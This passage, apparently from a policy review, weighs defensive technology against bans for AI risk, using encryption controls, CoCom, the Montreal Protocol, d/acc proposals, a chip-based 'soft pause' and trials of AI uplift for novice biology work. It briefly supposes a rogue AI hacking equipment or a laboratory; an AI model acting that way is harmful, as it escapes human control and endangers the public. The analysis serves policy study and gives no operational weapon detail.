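| Only the defenders get the AI | 1 | 40 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| Attackers get the AI and defenders find the flaw instantly | 10 | No limit | 0.1 | 0.37 |

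A delay of 0.1 years is about five weeks. When both sides search ten times faster, the defenders are as likely as before to find the flaw first, but the attackers get ten times as much searching done during the delay. Better detection cannot make up for this, because even defenders who found the flaw instantly would get the fix installed before attackers found it only 37% of the time. To get the probability back to 0.72, people would have to install the fix in under four days. A government survey cited by Murphy and Stone found that only 32% of British businesses even had a policy of installing updates within two weeks.

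The formula can also estimate the benefit of delaying attackers. Suppose a restriction kept the faster tool from them for six months while defenders used it. The defenders would almost certainly find an existing flaw and install the fix in that time, so the chance of staying safe would be about 0.88 instead of 0.29. Six months is within the lag that the UK AISI measured between open and closed models. But the head start would not protect against flaws that programmers introduced afterwards, or protect machines whose owners took longer than six months to install fixes.

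The example overstates defenders' chances because a published patch shows attackers where to look, so their rate of discovery should jump just when machines are waiting for the fix. If that rate rose from 1 to 20 a year in the starting case, the chance of staying safe would fall from 0.72 to 0.11. Real programs also contain many flaws. With 20 independent flaws, attackers could expect to exploit five or six in the starting case and about 14 once AI had sped up both sides.

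The formula's other simplifications could favour either side. The two searches may not be independent, some flaws are much harder to find than others, and machines receive a fix at different times. The formula also doesn't measure harm, because attackers may not use a flaw even when they could.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) uses the same race between two searchers but lets the attacker decide how hard to try. If the attacker wins, repair begins only after the break-in. If the attacker's effort stays the same, faster repair therefore shortens the damage but doesn't prevent the break-in. However, a shorter break-in is worth less to the attacker, so a calculating attacker will put in less effort or give up.

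The attacker gives up when the defender's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate reaches a threshold. The threshold rises with the value of a successful attack and the productivity of the attacker's search, and falls as searching gets more expensive. If AI made the search ten times as productive, the defender would need to raise the product of the two rates tenfold, for instance by making discovery and repair each only about 3.2 times faster. This result depends on the attacker comparing costs with benefits and being able to see how well prepared the defender is, which describes a ransomware gang better than a government intent on sabotage.

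Majumdar and Chavan also show that if the list of possible attacks is fixed, a defender who keeps testing, fixes what turns up and never undoes an earlier fix will eventually close every gap. If the list keeps growing, the defender can eventually close each gap and still have one open at every moment. Defenders finish much sooner when each repair blocks a whole family of attacks. Testers who pick at random from 100 attacks and fix them individually need about 519 rounds on average to fix them all, but about 29 if the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair blocks one family.

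### Six conditions for replacing a ban

Encryption was a repair of that broader kind. HTTPS made every cable tap and every hostile Wi-Fi router less useful, including the ones nobody knew about. The history of encryption suggests six conditions under which a defence can replace a ban, though nobody has tested them as a set.

1. Attack costs outrun defence costs. As both sides spend more, the attacker should fall further behind, as happens with longer keys. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives an example that may fail this condition: even a very capable protein-prediction model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.
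2. The defence copies cheaply. Let's Encrypt could serve millions of websites with a small staff. Vaccines and air filters cost money for every person or building they protect.
3. A few actors can switch it on for everyone. WhatsApp did this with an update, while few people ever chose Firefox's strict HTTPS setting.
4. It works against unknown attackers. A cipher keeps out a foreign spy and a bored teenager equally well, and nobody has to identify either of them first.
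5. Failures during rollout are survivable. Most web browsing was unencrypted for some 15 years after the export rules changed. People lost money and privacy, but society could afford to wait.
6. A ban would remove the defence itself. The export rules put weak encryption into the products that ordinary people used, so the restriction left them exposed.

The first five conditions concern whether the defence is good enough to replace a ban, and the sixth concerns the ban's drawbacks. If the sixth condition does not hold, a government can pay for the defence and keep the ban too.

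One success can't show which of the six conditions are essential. Smallpox vaccination didn't meet the third, since health workers had to reach people one at a time, yet it eradicated the disease. But the final campaign took about a decade, and a delay that long is acceptable only if the harm in the meantime is tolerable. The list may also be missing commercial demand. Banks, shops and software companies wanted strong encryption for their own reasons, and a defence with no paying customers would have had a harder time against the same export rules.

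### Cold War controls on physical goods

A fair test must include cases in which restriction did better. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. It lasted 45 years and grew to 17 members. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, judge that for practical purposes it worked, though they describe many failures.

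No treaty bound the members, and only the United States controlled what happened to goods after their first sale abroad. The early lists of restricted goods included typewriters. Smugglers obtained American computers that helped Soviet engineers design missiles and aircraft. In the worst scandal, in the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled manufacturing equipment. Norwegian officials recorded the shipment as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japanese officials recorded the machines as older models that the rules did not cover. The Soviet Union used the equipment to make its submarines quieter and harder for the US Navy to find.

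This case fails most of the six conditions. The West had no cheap way to counter quieter submarines. Its navies would have had to develop better detection equipment, buy it and fit it ship by ship, and no company could have switched it on for all of them. Refusing to sell the Soviet Union a machine tool also did not weaken Western defences.

Leaked machines did less damage than leaked software does. A smuggled computer breaks down, needs spare parts and can serve only one factory at a time. The suppliers in the Toshiba case were still updating the equipment's software at Soviet sites between 1982 and 1984, so the buyers needed help even after the goods arrived. A single leaked copy of PGP could be duplicated for everyone in the world. An export control on machines can therefore be worth having if it stops most shipments, but a control on a program has to stop nearly every copy from getting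 out.

It is clearer that CoCom slowed the Soviet Union than by how much. Galeev and Sastry describe Soviet agencies bidding against each other for the same Western machines. A truck factory, a weapons plant, the state tourist company and the Olympic committee might all try to buy the same model of IBM computer, so some of the Soviet lag was self-inflicted. They also call CoCom's results mixed, and stress that its conditions were unusually favourable because the world was clearly divided and one side had most of the leading technology.

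Galeev and Sastry are interested in CoCom because the United States now restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chips are physical, so CoCom is a closer comparison than encryption. But China sells technology to the world, controls minerals that chipmakers need and can recruit foreign engineers, all to a far greater degree than the Soviet Union could. Chip controls can slow down the development of a model, but they do little once someone has published it.

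### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later revisions required a full phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

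In 1987 newspapers reported that the US interior secretary, Donald Hodel, preferred a purely defensive policy of hats, sunglasses and sun cream to an international agreement on CFCs, though Hodel disputed the reports. Sun cream protects skin from ultraviolet light, but each person has to keep buying it and putting it on, and it does nothing for crops or plankton. A delay in cutting CFCs would also have prolonged the damage, because they stay in the atmosphere for decades.

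The CFC ban worked alongside substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, had scaled back its research on alternative gases around 1980, when further American regulation looked unlikely, and revived it in 1986, when a treaty looked likely. The prospect of a ban gave companies a reason to develop other gases, and governments found it easier to tighten the rules once these substitutes were available. Poorer countries received money to switch, and the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

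Enforcement was feasible because CFCs came from a fairly small number of chemical plants and scientists could measure them in the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Some replacement gases are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too.

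A substitute of this kind removes the reason for making the dangerous product but, unlike a defensive technology, does not protect anyone from it. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a model that does the useful work without the dangerous skill. That may be possible for a model that tutors schoolchildren. It is much harder in software security, where defenders need the same flaw-finding ability that attackers want.

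### RAND's four technologies

Physical assets were one of four features on which Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering.

| Technology | Security or safety risk | Dual use | High barriers to developing it | Physical assets to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The internet | No | Yes | Falling over time | Yes |
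| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Nuclear technology is the strongest case for restriction. President Kennedy feared in the 1960s that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, although dozens could have, and South Africa gave its weapons up. Inspectors could monitor fissile material, weapons tests and delivery systems, which are much easier to track than knowledge. The defence was also poor. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the attacker to gain on missile defences as both sides spend more. However, Generous and colleagues note that the nuclear powers combined restriction with deterrence and with defences such as bunkers and anti-missile systems.

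The internet did well with little restriction, but its designers did not face an obvious danger to human life at the start. The American government paid for the early research, then lost some influence when it handed control to private bodies. The Internet Engineering Task Force once refused a government request to change technical standards so that the authorities could intercept communications more easily.

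In genetic engineering, researchers restrained themselves. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried that a modified microbe might cause cancer. Researchers agreed to pause certain experiments, and laboratories everywhere complied. In 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, officials and journalists as well as scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for resuming the work. The participants were mostly a small group of specialists discussing a fairly narrow question of safety.

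A later attempt at restraint went worse. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited as embryos. Other researchers had known about the work but not stopped it. The scientist went to prison, but leading biologists could not agree on whether a new moratorium was worthwhile, partly because the argument now involved ethics and commercial interests.

Vermeer's classification of genetic engineering as not dual-use is the weakest part of the comparison. It describes the field at the time of Asilomar, and Vermeer deliberately leaves out synthetic biology and biological weapons. These are the areas of biology where people worry most about AI, and including them would change the entry in the table.

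Vermeer concludes that the right model for AI depends on how the technology develops. If dangerous systems need scarce physical equipment, inspections like those used for nuclear technology might work. If the risks prove small, the internet's lighter approach would do. For AI that is both dangerous and easy to build, Vermeer warns against repeating the encryption controls, which put security in conflict with commerce and failed, and prefers something closer to Asilomar. That approach requires researchers to agree about the danger. In 2023 a public letter called for a pause in AI development, but according to Vermeer many of the people who signed it continued their work anyway.

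The comparison covers ways of controlling a technology but not whether a good defence existed, so it provides limited evidence about when a defence can replace a ban.

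## Proposals to speed up defensive technology, 2002 to 2026

What people choose to work on beforehand partly determines whether a good defence exists when a danger arrives. Several writers have proposed moving money and talent towards protective technologies so that they are ready before the dangerous ones spread.

### Changing the order of invention

In *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of dangers that could destroy humanity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that governments slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce the danger. He called this "differential technological development". He argued that governments probably can't stop a technology that has large commercial potential, and that some people will evade any ban if the technology needs no rare materials or big factories. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a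 single violation could be fatal if the technology is a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild. Bostrom thought governments have more influence over when technologies arrive than over whether they do. In biology, his proposal meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying new biological weapons.

Bostrom did not offer defence as a substitute for prohibition. In the same paper, he imagines a laboratory that has just learned to build almost anything atom by atom, at a time when a destructive replicator is much easier to make than a defence against it. He wanted governments to restrict the technology until the defence was in place and, as a last resort, to use force against a country that refused.

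Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for research funders and regulators. They recommend delaying or halting technologies that increase a risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it. A chapter by Sandberg, one of the team, also titled *Differential Technology Development*, distinguishes the three. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology, as coded locks do for nuclear weapons. A defensive technology leaves it unchanged but reduces the harm it does. A substitute does the same job with less risk, such as solar power in place of coal.

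The approach requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, and they present the approach as one part of governing technology, not a replacement for the rest. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), makes the same argument under a different name.

Predictions about which technologies will be dangerous can be badly wrong. In the 1960s the Soviet researcher Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that did not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later translated it and used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature. Physicists could tell long before 1945 that a nuclear bomb would be far more powerful than a chemical one, because nuclear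 reactions release so much more energy.

The evidence that people can change the timing is better. The price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90%. Early support for solar panels, when they were expensive, helped make them cheap. But that took decades, and people already wanted the electricity.

Sandberg also argues that it is easier to speed up a defence than to stop a dangerous project, because a ban has to hold for everyone. Suppose 20 laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of releasing something dangerous. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The same arithmetic helps a defence, which needs only one of 20 possible funders to back it. This somewhat overstates the advantage of defence, because one foundation can pay to invent a vaccine, but a great many people still have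 to take it.

His clearest example comes from cryptography. A large quantum computer could break the public-key methods that protect the internet, so cryptographers are developing replacements before anyone has built such a machine. Unlike most defenders, they know in advance what the attack would be and which methods it would break.

### Buterin's four kinds of defence

In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published *My techno-optimism*. Fortune (2023) described the 10,000-word essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted technology to advance faster. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed, and that AI needed unusual care. He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or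 differential.

d/acc differs from Bostrom's version in favouring decentralisation. Bostrom was willing to let a coalition of powerful states force the rest to comply, whereas Buterin distrusts any plan that gives a small group extreme power and relies on it to behave well. He argues that good defences reduce the need for such power. A country that can make vaccines quickly has less reason to pursue people for spreading a disease, and the police have less reason to invade people's privacy in search of hackers if computers are secure. Buterin's favourite example is Switzerland, which had a weak central government but survived among stronger neighbours with the help of its mountains.

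Buterin divides defence into four kinds. Two protect the physical world, one at large scales and one at small scales. The other two protect information, and he separates them by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is.

| Kind of defence | What it deals with | Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Macro physical | War and the breakdown of infrastructure | Satellite internet, local production of essential goods |
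| Micro physical, or biological | Disease, natural or engineered | Air filters, vaccines, early detection of outbreaks |
| Cyber | Attacks where the attacker is obvious, such as the theft of a digital wallet | Secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems, cryptography |
| Information | Disputes over who is misleading whom | Community Notes, prediction markets |

In the first group, Buterin thinks resilient infrastructure is more underrated than missile defence, because broken supply chains would probably cause most deaths in a nuclear war. The last group includes Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts. It favours notes that people across the political spectrum approve, so no official has to decide what is true.

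Signed media provenance is a form of information defence that uses tools from encryption. Under C2PA, a standard that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others have developed since 2021, a camera or editing program computes a short fingerprint of an image, adds a record of how the image was made, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature, and altering the image makes the signature invalid. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, sign photos taken with their built-in camera app, and Leica, Sony and Nikon have sold cameras that can sign photos. Social networks have been slower to adopt the standard. When the *Washington Post* uploaded a signed AI-generated video to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it was artificial. Nikon revoked its certificates in September 2025 after a photographer got a camera to sign an inauthentic image.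 Even a valid signature cannot show that the photographer didn't stage the scene. Signed photos also do little good until viewers expect signatures and distrust pictures without them, whereas HTTPS protected its first users immediately.

### Liability and a pause button

The criticism of his essay that Buterin found most compelling came from people worried about AI safety. They told him that d/acc would be fine if powerful AI were 50 years away, but that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might arrive in about six. That would leave no time to build the defences, they argued, so someone also had to slow the dangerous work. His follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), accepts much of this and discusses two measures governments could take.

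One proposal is legal liability for harm done with AI. Buterin would mainly hold users responsible, since they decide what the AI does. But many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also accept liability for companies that develop models or offer them as a service. A more unusual suggestion is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over, for instance by hacking, and uses it to do catastrophic harm. Every company with computers or a biology laboratory would then have a financial reason to secure them. But it would also mean suing the victims of break-ins, including hospitals with little money for security.

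Buterin prefers liability to detailed rules because rules go out of date. In 2024 California's legislature considered a bill, SB 1047, that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model similar in quality to the best ones for about $6 million, according to a figure Buterin cites. But liability does not apply to armed forces, which he considers the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligent AI.

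If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support a "soft pause", which would cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would contain a trusted component that stopped them working unless three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, each supplied a signature every week. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not shut down one country's data centres and spare another's. Laptops and phones would be exempt.

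Because the chips need all three signatures, any one of the three bodies could stop them by refusing to sign, which is awkward for a movement that distrusts concentrated power. Chips made before the rule would keep running unless governments removed them. The scheme is easier to enforce than a ban on software because it controls large, expensive machines.

Buterin calls both measures stopgaps. He expects that whatever a supercomputer can do, a laptop will probably be able to do five years later, so the defences have to be ready by then. The 2025 version of d/acc is therefore mainly an argument for buying time, like Bostrom's. It includes a pause button, so citing it as a case against all restrictions on AI misrepresents it.

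Buterin would apply a pause to everyone equally, and thinks the public would prefer that. In each of nine polls of his Twitter followers, a majority preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting a single group monopolise it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, points out that this sample is obviously biased, because people who follow the founder of a decentralised currency are bound to dislike central control.

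### Resilience or nonproliferation

Bernardi and colleagues base their case for societal adaptation, as Gandhi and colleagues note, on the expectation that safeguards built into AI models will become less effective. Their proposals include training and institutions as well as new inventions, so they rely less on technology than d/acc does. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for AI safety also includes hardening society, for example by using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly, but the company treats this as a supplement to safeguards on its models and limits on who can use them.

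Kapoor and Narayanan contrasted resilience with nonproliferation in a 2026 exchange with the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted their view that AI would change the labour market slowly, but he was much more worried about its dangers, because new abilities emerge that even its developers did not expect. He thought this could justify extraordinary rules to stop companies selling products that are too dangerous.

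In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan give three signs that an intervention is extraordinary: it acts on harms that are expected but not yet seen, it restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, or it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification needs to be. They do not reject every restriction, and they call American export controls on AI chips a modest intervention. They also think that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

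Kapoor and Narayanan worry mainly about escalation. Capable models spread within months, so a government determined to keep a capability rare would have to restrict open-weight models, and then paid access to closed ones. They ask whether the government would go on to control the movement of researchers, and want supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance where they would stop. This is a fair demand, and those who rely on resilience should likewise say how much harm would change their minds.

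Kapoor and Narayanan cite the computer worms that spread across the early internet as evidence that resilience can work. The worms did billions of dollars of damage, but governments did not restrict access to computers. Instead, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and got better at patching. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was rough, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. A society can live through a few years of such disruption, but Thompson is also concerned about biological attacks, which could kill a great many people in that time.

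They also don't fully answer Thompson's point about unexpected abilities. They reply that resilience helps wherever a risk comes from, which is true of spare hospital capacity or good backups. But many of the measures they list, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, protect against dangers that someone has already identified. Their best argument is that if nonproliferation is the main defence, a single discovery that makes models much cheaper to train could defeat the ban and expose everyone at once. That is a strong reason to build defences, but it applies whether or not there is also a ban.

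Kapoor and Narayanan offer a plausible explanation for why governments still neglect resilience. A president can act alone against a handful of AI companies, and it feels fair to put the burden on the firms that create the risk. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation from many agencies, as well as from schools, hospitals and power companies that have other priorities.

### Defence in every domain

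Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are much more pessimistic. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction by default and wants governments to build an international "off switch" for AI development. They argue that if dangerous capabilities spread to everyone, defence has to work against every weapon of mass destruction, and that threats of retaliation cannot make up for missing defences because some terrorists are willing to die. They doubt that defence can stay ahead of offence in every area and expect biological weapons in particular to remain much easier to make than to defend against.

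This is a demanding standard. If, for example, there were five such dangers and a separate defence against each had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be 0.9^5, or 59%. The real chances are unknown, and Barnett and Scher present their view of biology as an expectation, not a measurement. But anyone who claims that defence can replace prohibition in general, rather than only for software, has to meet this standard.

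Buterin has replied that attackers can have the advantage in one domain without disaster, because strong defences in others can compensate. Cannons defeated castles, but it isn't clear that warfare as a whole became easier for attackers. This compensation works when an attack has to pass through several domains. Good computer security may stop a rogue AI that has to hack a laboratory before it can make a virus, but it does nothing to stop a person who already has a laboratory.

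Barnett and Scher think d/acc would be more viable with strict controls on the supply of dangerous materials. They also raise the possibility of surveillance by AI monitors whose memories are wiped, so that they could report threats without keeping records of people's private lives. Monitoring DNA synthesis might reduce some biological risks with little downside. These changes would make d/acc safer by adding restrictions to it.

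Nielsen, who likes much of d/acc, has a related worry about "recipes for ruin", his term for undiscovered technologies that could threaten civilisation and that anyone could easily make once the method was known. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, the only protection may be never to discover them, and d/acc offers no way to prevent their discovery. Nobody knows whether they exist. Nielsen notes, though, that people have given up profitable technologies before, including asbestos and leaded fuel.

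### Tools that serve either side

Some defensive research creates dangers. Scientists have proposed vaccines that would spread between wild animals like an infection, which would be a cheap way to stop a disease before it reached people. But the same methods could help someone spread a harmful virus. Sandberg suggests delivering such vaccines without a virus where possible, or ensuring that the modification cannot be inherited. A defence may also encourage its owner to take risks. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, an essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, points out that a country with better bunkers might be more willing to start a war.

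Nielsen also questions the word "defensive", arguing that these technologies preserve an existing state of affairs, which may be good or bad. For example, researchers try to make AI models resist users who want to trick them into misbehaving. This resistance protects the public from criminals, but it would equally protect a dictator's surveillance system from citizens trying to disable it. Nielsen adds that many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive, and that a group could kill people by withholding a vaccine, though nobody would call a vaccine an offensive weapon.

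Buterin accepts that some technologies are hard to classify but does not think this defeats the principle, just as arguments over the meaning of freedom do not make freedom worthless. That seems right for air filters, which are very hard to use against anyone. It is less convincing for AI models that find software flaws, because whether they help attackers or defenders depends almost entirely on who uses them and how quickly. A funder could avoid much of the argument by asking who would gain if everybody had the technology and who would gain if only one side had it.

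A vague label is also easy to abuse. Buterin told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, in 2024 that when he recommends something to Ethereum developers, they typically change about 10% of what they do and redescribe the other 90% as part of his vision. He had some sympathy with the fear that people racing to build powerful AI would similarly redescribe their work as d/acc.

### Who pays for protection

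Clean air and secure software are public goods, which protect even people who never paid for them. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods because companies cannot charge everyone who benefits. Nielsen's example is the Covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would have been better off in the long run if the makers had earned ten times the profit, because more companies would then prepare for the next pandemic. He complains that d/acc does not explain how to make safety profitable.

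Strong encryption had less of this problem because businesses wanted it for themselves, though free certificates and the Signal protocol still needed outside support.

Buterin proposes liability, which would give companies a reason to buy protection, and new ways of distributing donations. He had earlier promoted quadratic funding, which divides a central fund among projects according to a score. Each project's score is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, so a hundred people who give $1 each produce a score of 10,000, while one person who gives $100 produces a score of 100. The method rewards broad support, but it tends to underfund essential software that few people know about.

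In Buterin's newer scheme, deep funding, jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. He thinks people answer such narrow questions better than broad ones. In one study, people offered roughly $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000 or 200,000 of them. Competing AI models then estimate the comparisons that no juror has made, and the scheme uses the combination of models that best matches the jurors' answers. This might lead to wiser spending, but it doesn't resolve Nielsen's question of where the money should come from.

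### Projects under the d/acc name

The largest sum connected with d/acc came from Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. In 2021 its promoters gave Buterin a large share of the coins, and he passed many of them to CryptoRelief, a group responding to Covid in India. He expected them to sell for $25 million at most, but they sold for about $470 million. CryptoRelief spent more than half of that on the emergency and on India's medical infrastructure. Another part went to Balvi, a new organisation that funds open-source work on air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, rapid tests, vaccines and the early detection of outbreaks.

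Balvi fits the description of d/acc well, but it began before the name existed. The clearest new programme came from Entrepreneur First, which helps people start businesses. In 2024, inspired by Buterin's essay, it launched a course for founders of defensive technology companies. It offered founders 12 weeks of living expenses in return for an option to invest $250,000, then another 12 weeks of help raising money. This is a sensible way to start companies, but it favours defences that can be sold.

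In November 2024 Ethereum's developer conference, Devcon (2024), held a one-day d/acc summit on subjects from biological defence to cryptocurrency security. Buterin was pleased that people from different fields took an interest in each other's work. Two months later he wrote that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, were still proprietary. He had told 80,000 Hours that many basic protections against disease were not being put in place, though they required no coercion and would cost the government perhaps $5 billion at most.

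## Defences against AI-assisted biological attack, 2020 to 2026

Most of the protections Buterin has funded, such as air filters and germ-killing light, would work against natural diseases as well as deliberate ones, so flu and Covid are reason enough to want them. The more AI helps someone who wants to start an outbreak, the more urgently a country needs them.

### How much AI helps an attacker

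Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Two trials published in February 2026, one on computers and one in a laboratory, measured how much AI helps novices.

AI models helped novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' ability. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them.

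The laboratory trial found much less benefit from AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people, mostly undergraduates, spend eight weeks in a laboratory attempting tasks that model the production of a virus, without instruction. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pooling all the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

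Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and notebooks and found that faulty plans contributed to this result. Many people had taken it to mean that hands-on skill protects the public even when knowledge is freely available. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed a planning step that needed only a computer, but only 29 of them had a workable plan. The others had often received bad advice from the AI. Twelve people succeeded at the bench, which is 21% of the 56 but as many as 41% of those with a workable plan. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to 2027, though this doesn't prove that beginners would now succeed, since the people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory.

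Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

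AI help for trained scientists is a separate worry. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), experts are likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting more than entirely new abilities. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with experts, so the best evidence comes from AI companies' own assessments. Anthropic concluded that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the later Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested OpenAI's latest flagship model and found it highly capable in biology but not a distinct step beyond earlier models (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

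### Cleaner air and the Wells-Riley model

Many of the most dangerous respiratory diseases spread through indoor air. A building can reduce the germs in its air by bringing in outdoor air, filtering the indoor air, or killing the germs with ultraviolet light. Engineers measure all three in air changes per hour, the number of times per hour that clean air equal to the room's volume passes through it.

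The Wells-Riley model estimates a person's risk of infection in a shared room:

*P* = 1 − e^(−*Iqpt*/*Q*).

Here *I* is the number of infectious people, *q* is the rate at which each gives off infectious doses, *p* is the volume of air a person breathes per hour, *t* is the time spent in the room and *Q* is the flow of clean air. If the risk is 50% at two air changes an hour, the exponent is −0.693, because e^(−0.693) is 0.5. Twelve air changes an hour supply six times as much clean air, so the exponent becomes −0.116 and the risk falls to about 11%.

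| Air changes per hour | Risk of infection |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 29% |
| 6 | 21% |
| 12 | 11% |
| 24 | 6% |

That is a large benefit, but it grows far more slowly than the benefit of a longer encryption key. Once the risk is low, halving it again takes twice as much clean air, and so roughly twice the equipment, whereas one more bit halves an attacker's chance of guessing a key. Twenty more bits cut that chance a millionfold, while cutting the risk of infection as much would take something like a million times the air. An attacker can also offset the benefit by using a pathogen that makes infected people give off more infectious doses. If they give off six times as many, the risk at twelve air changes goes back up to 50%.

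The model assumes that air mixes evenly, so it misses infections passed on in close conversation. It also leaves out the cost. Raising a 200-cubic-metre classroom from two air changes an hour to twelve takes another 2,000 cubic metres of clean air an hour. Five portable filters at about $200 each could supply that, and a country with a million such classrooms would pay about $1 billion, plus electricity and replacement filters. Teachers might also switch the machines off during lessons because of the noise.

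Far-ultraviolet light could disinfect much more air for the same money. At a wavelength of around 222 nanometres, it damages microbes, but the dead outer layer of the skin absorbs most of it, so lamps can shine into an occupied room. In 2022 British researchers released bacteria into a room-sized chamber with five such lamps and measured a 98.4% fall in live airborne bacteria, equivalent to 184 extra air changes an hour. The lamps stayed within an American exposure limit for skin. In the Wells-Riley example, that would cut the 50% risk to below 1%. The lamps do produce some ozone, which can react with other chemicals in indoor air, so rooms still need ventilation.

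The results from occupied buildings are less impressive. During a measles epidemic in 1941, William Wells found that 13% of susceptible children caught the disease in classrooms with an older type of ultraviolet lamp, against 54% in classrooms without them. Later school trials found little benefit, probably because children also infected each other on buses and at home. A recent trial of ultraviolet units in the shared areas of four Australian care homes found no statistically significant fall in respiratory infections on its main measure, though a secondary analysis suggested a drop of about 12%.

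The cheapest complete far-ultraviolet lamps cost around $500 in 2025, but manufacturers made them in small numbers. Installing them in most schools, offices and stations would take years even if governments started now, because every building has its own owner, layout and budget.

### Masks, sewage and vaccines

Masks are quicker to deploy. An N95 respirator, a close-fitting disposable mask, filters out at least 95% of test particles and costs about a dollar. A reusable rubber respirator costs around $30 and lasts for years. A country could equip 50 million essential workers with these for about $1.5 billion, but it would have to buy them in advance. In early 2020 the US government thought it might need 3.5 billion N95s in a severe pandemic and had about 1% of that number.

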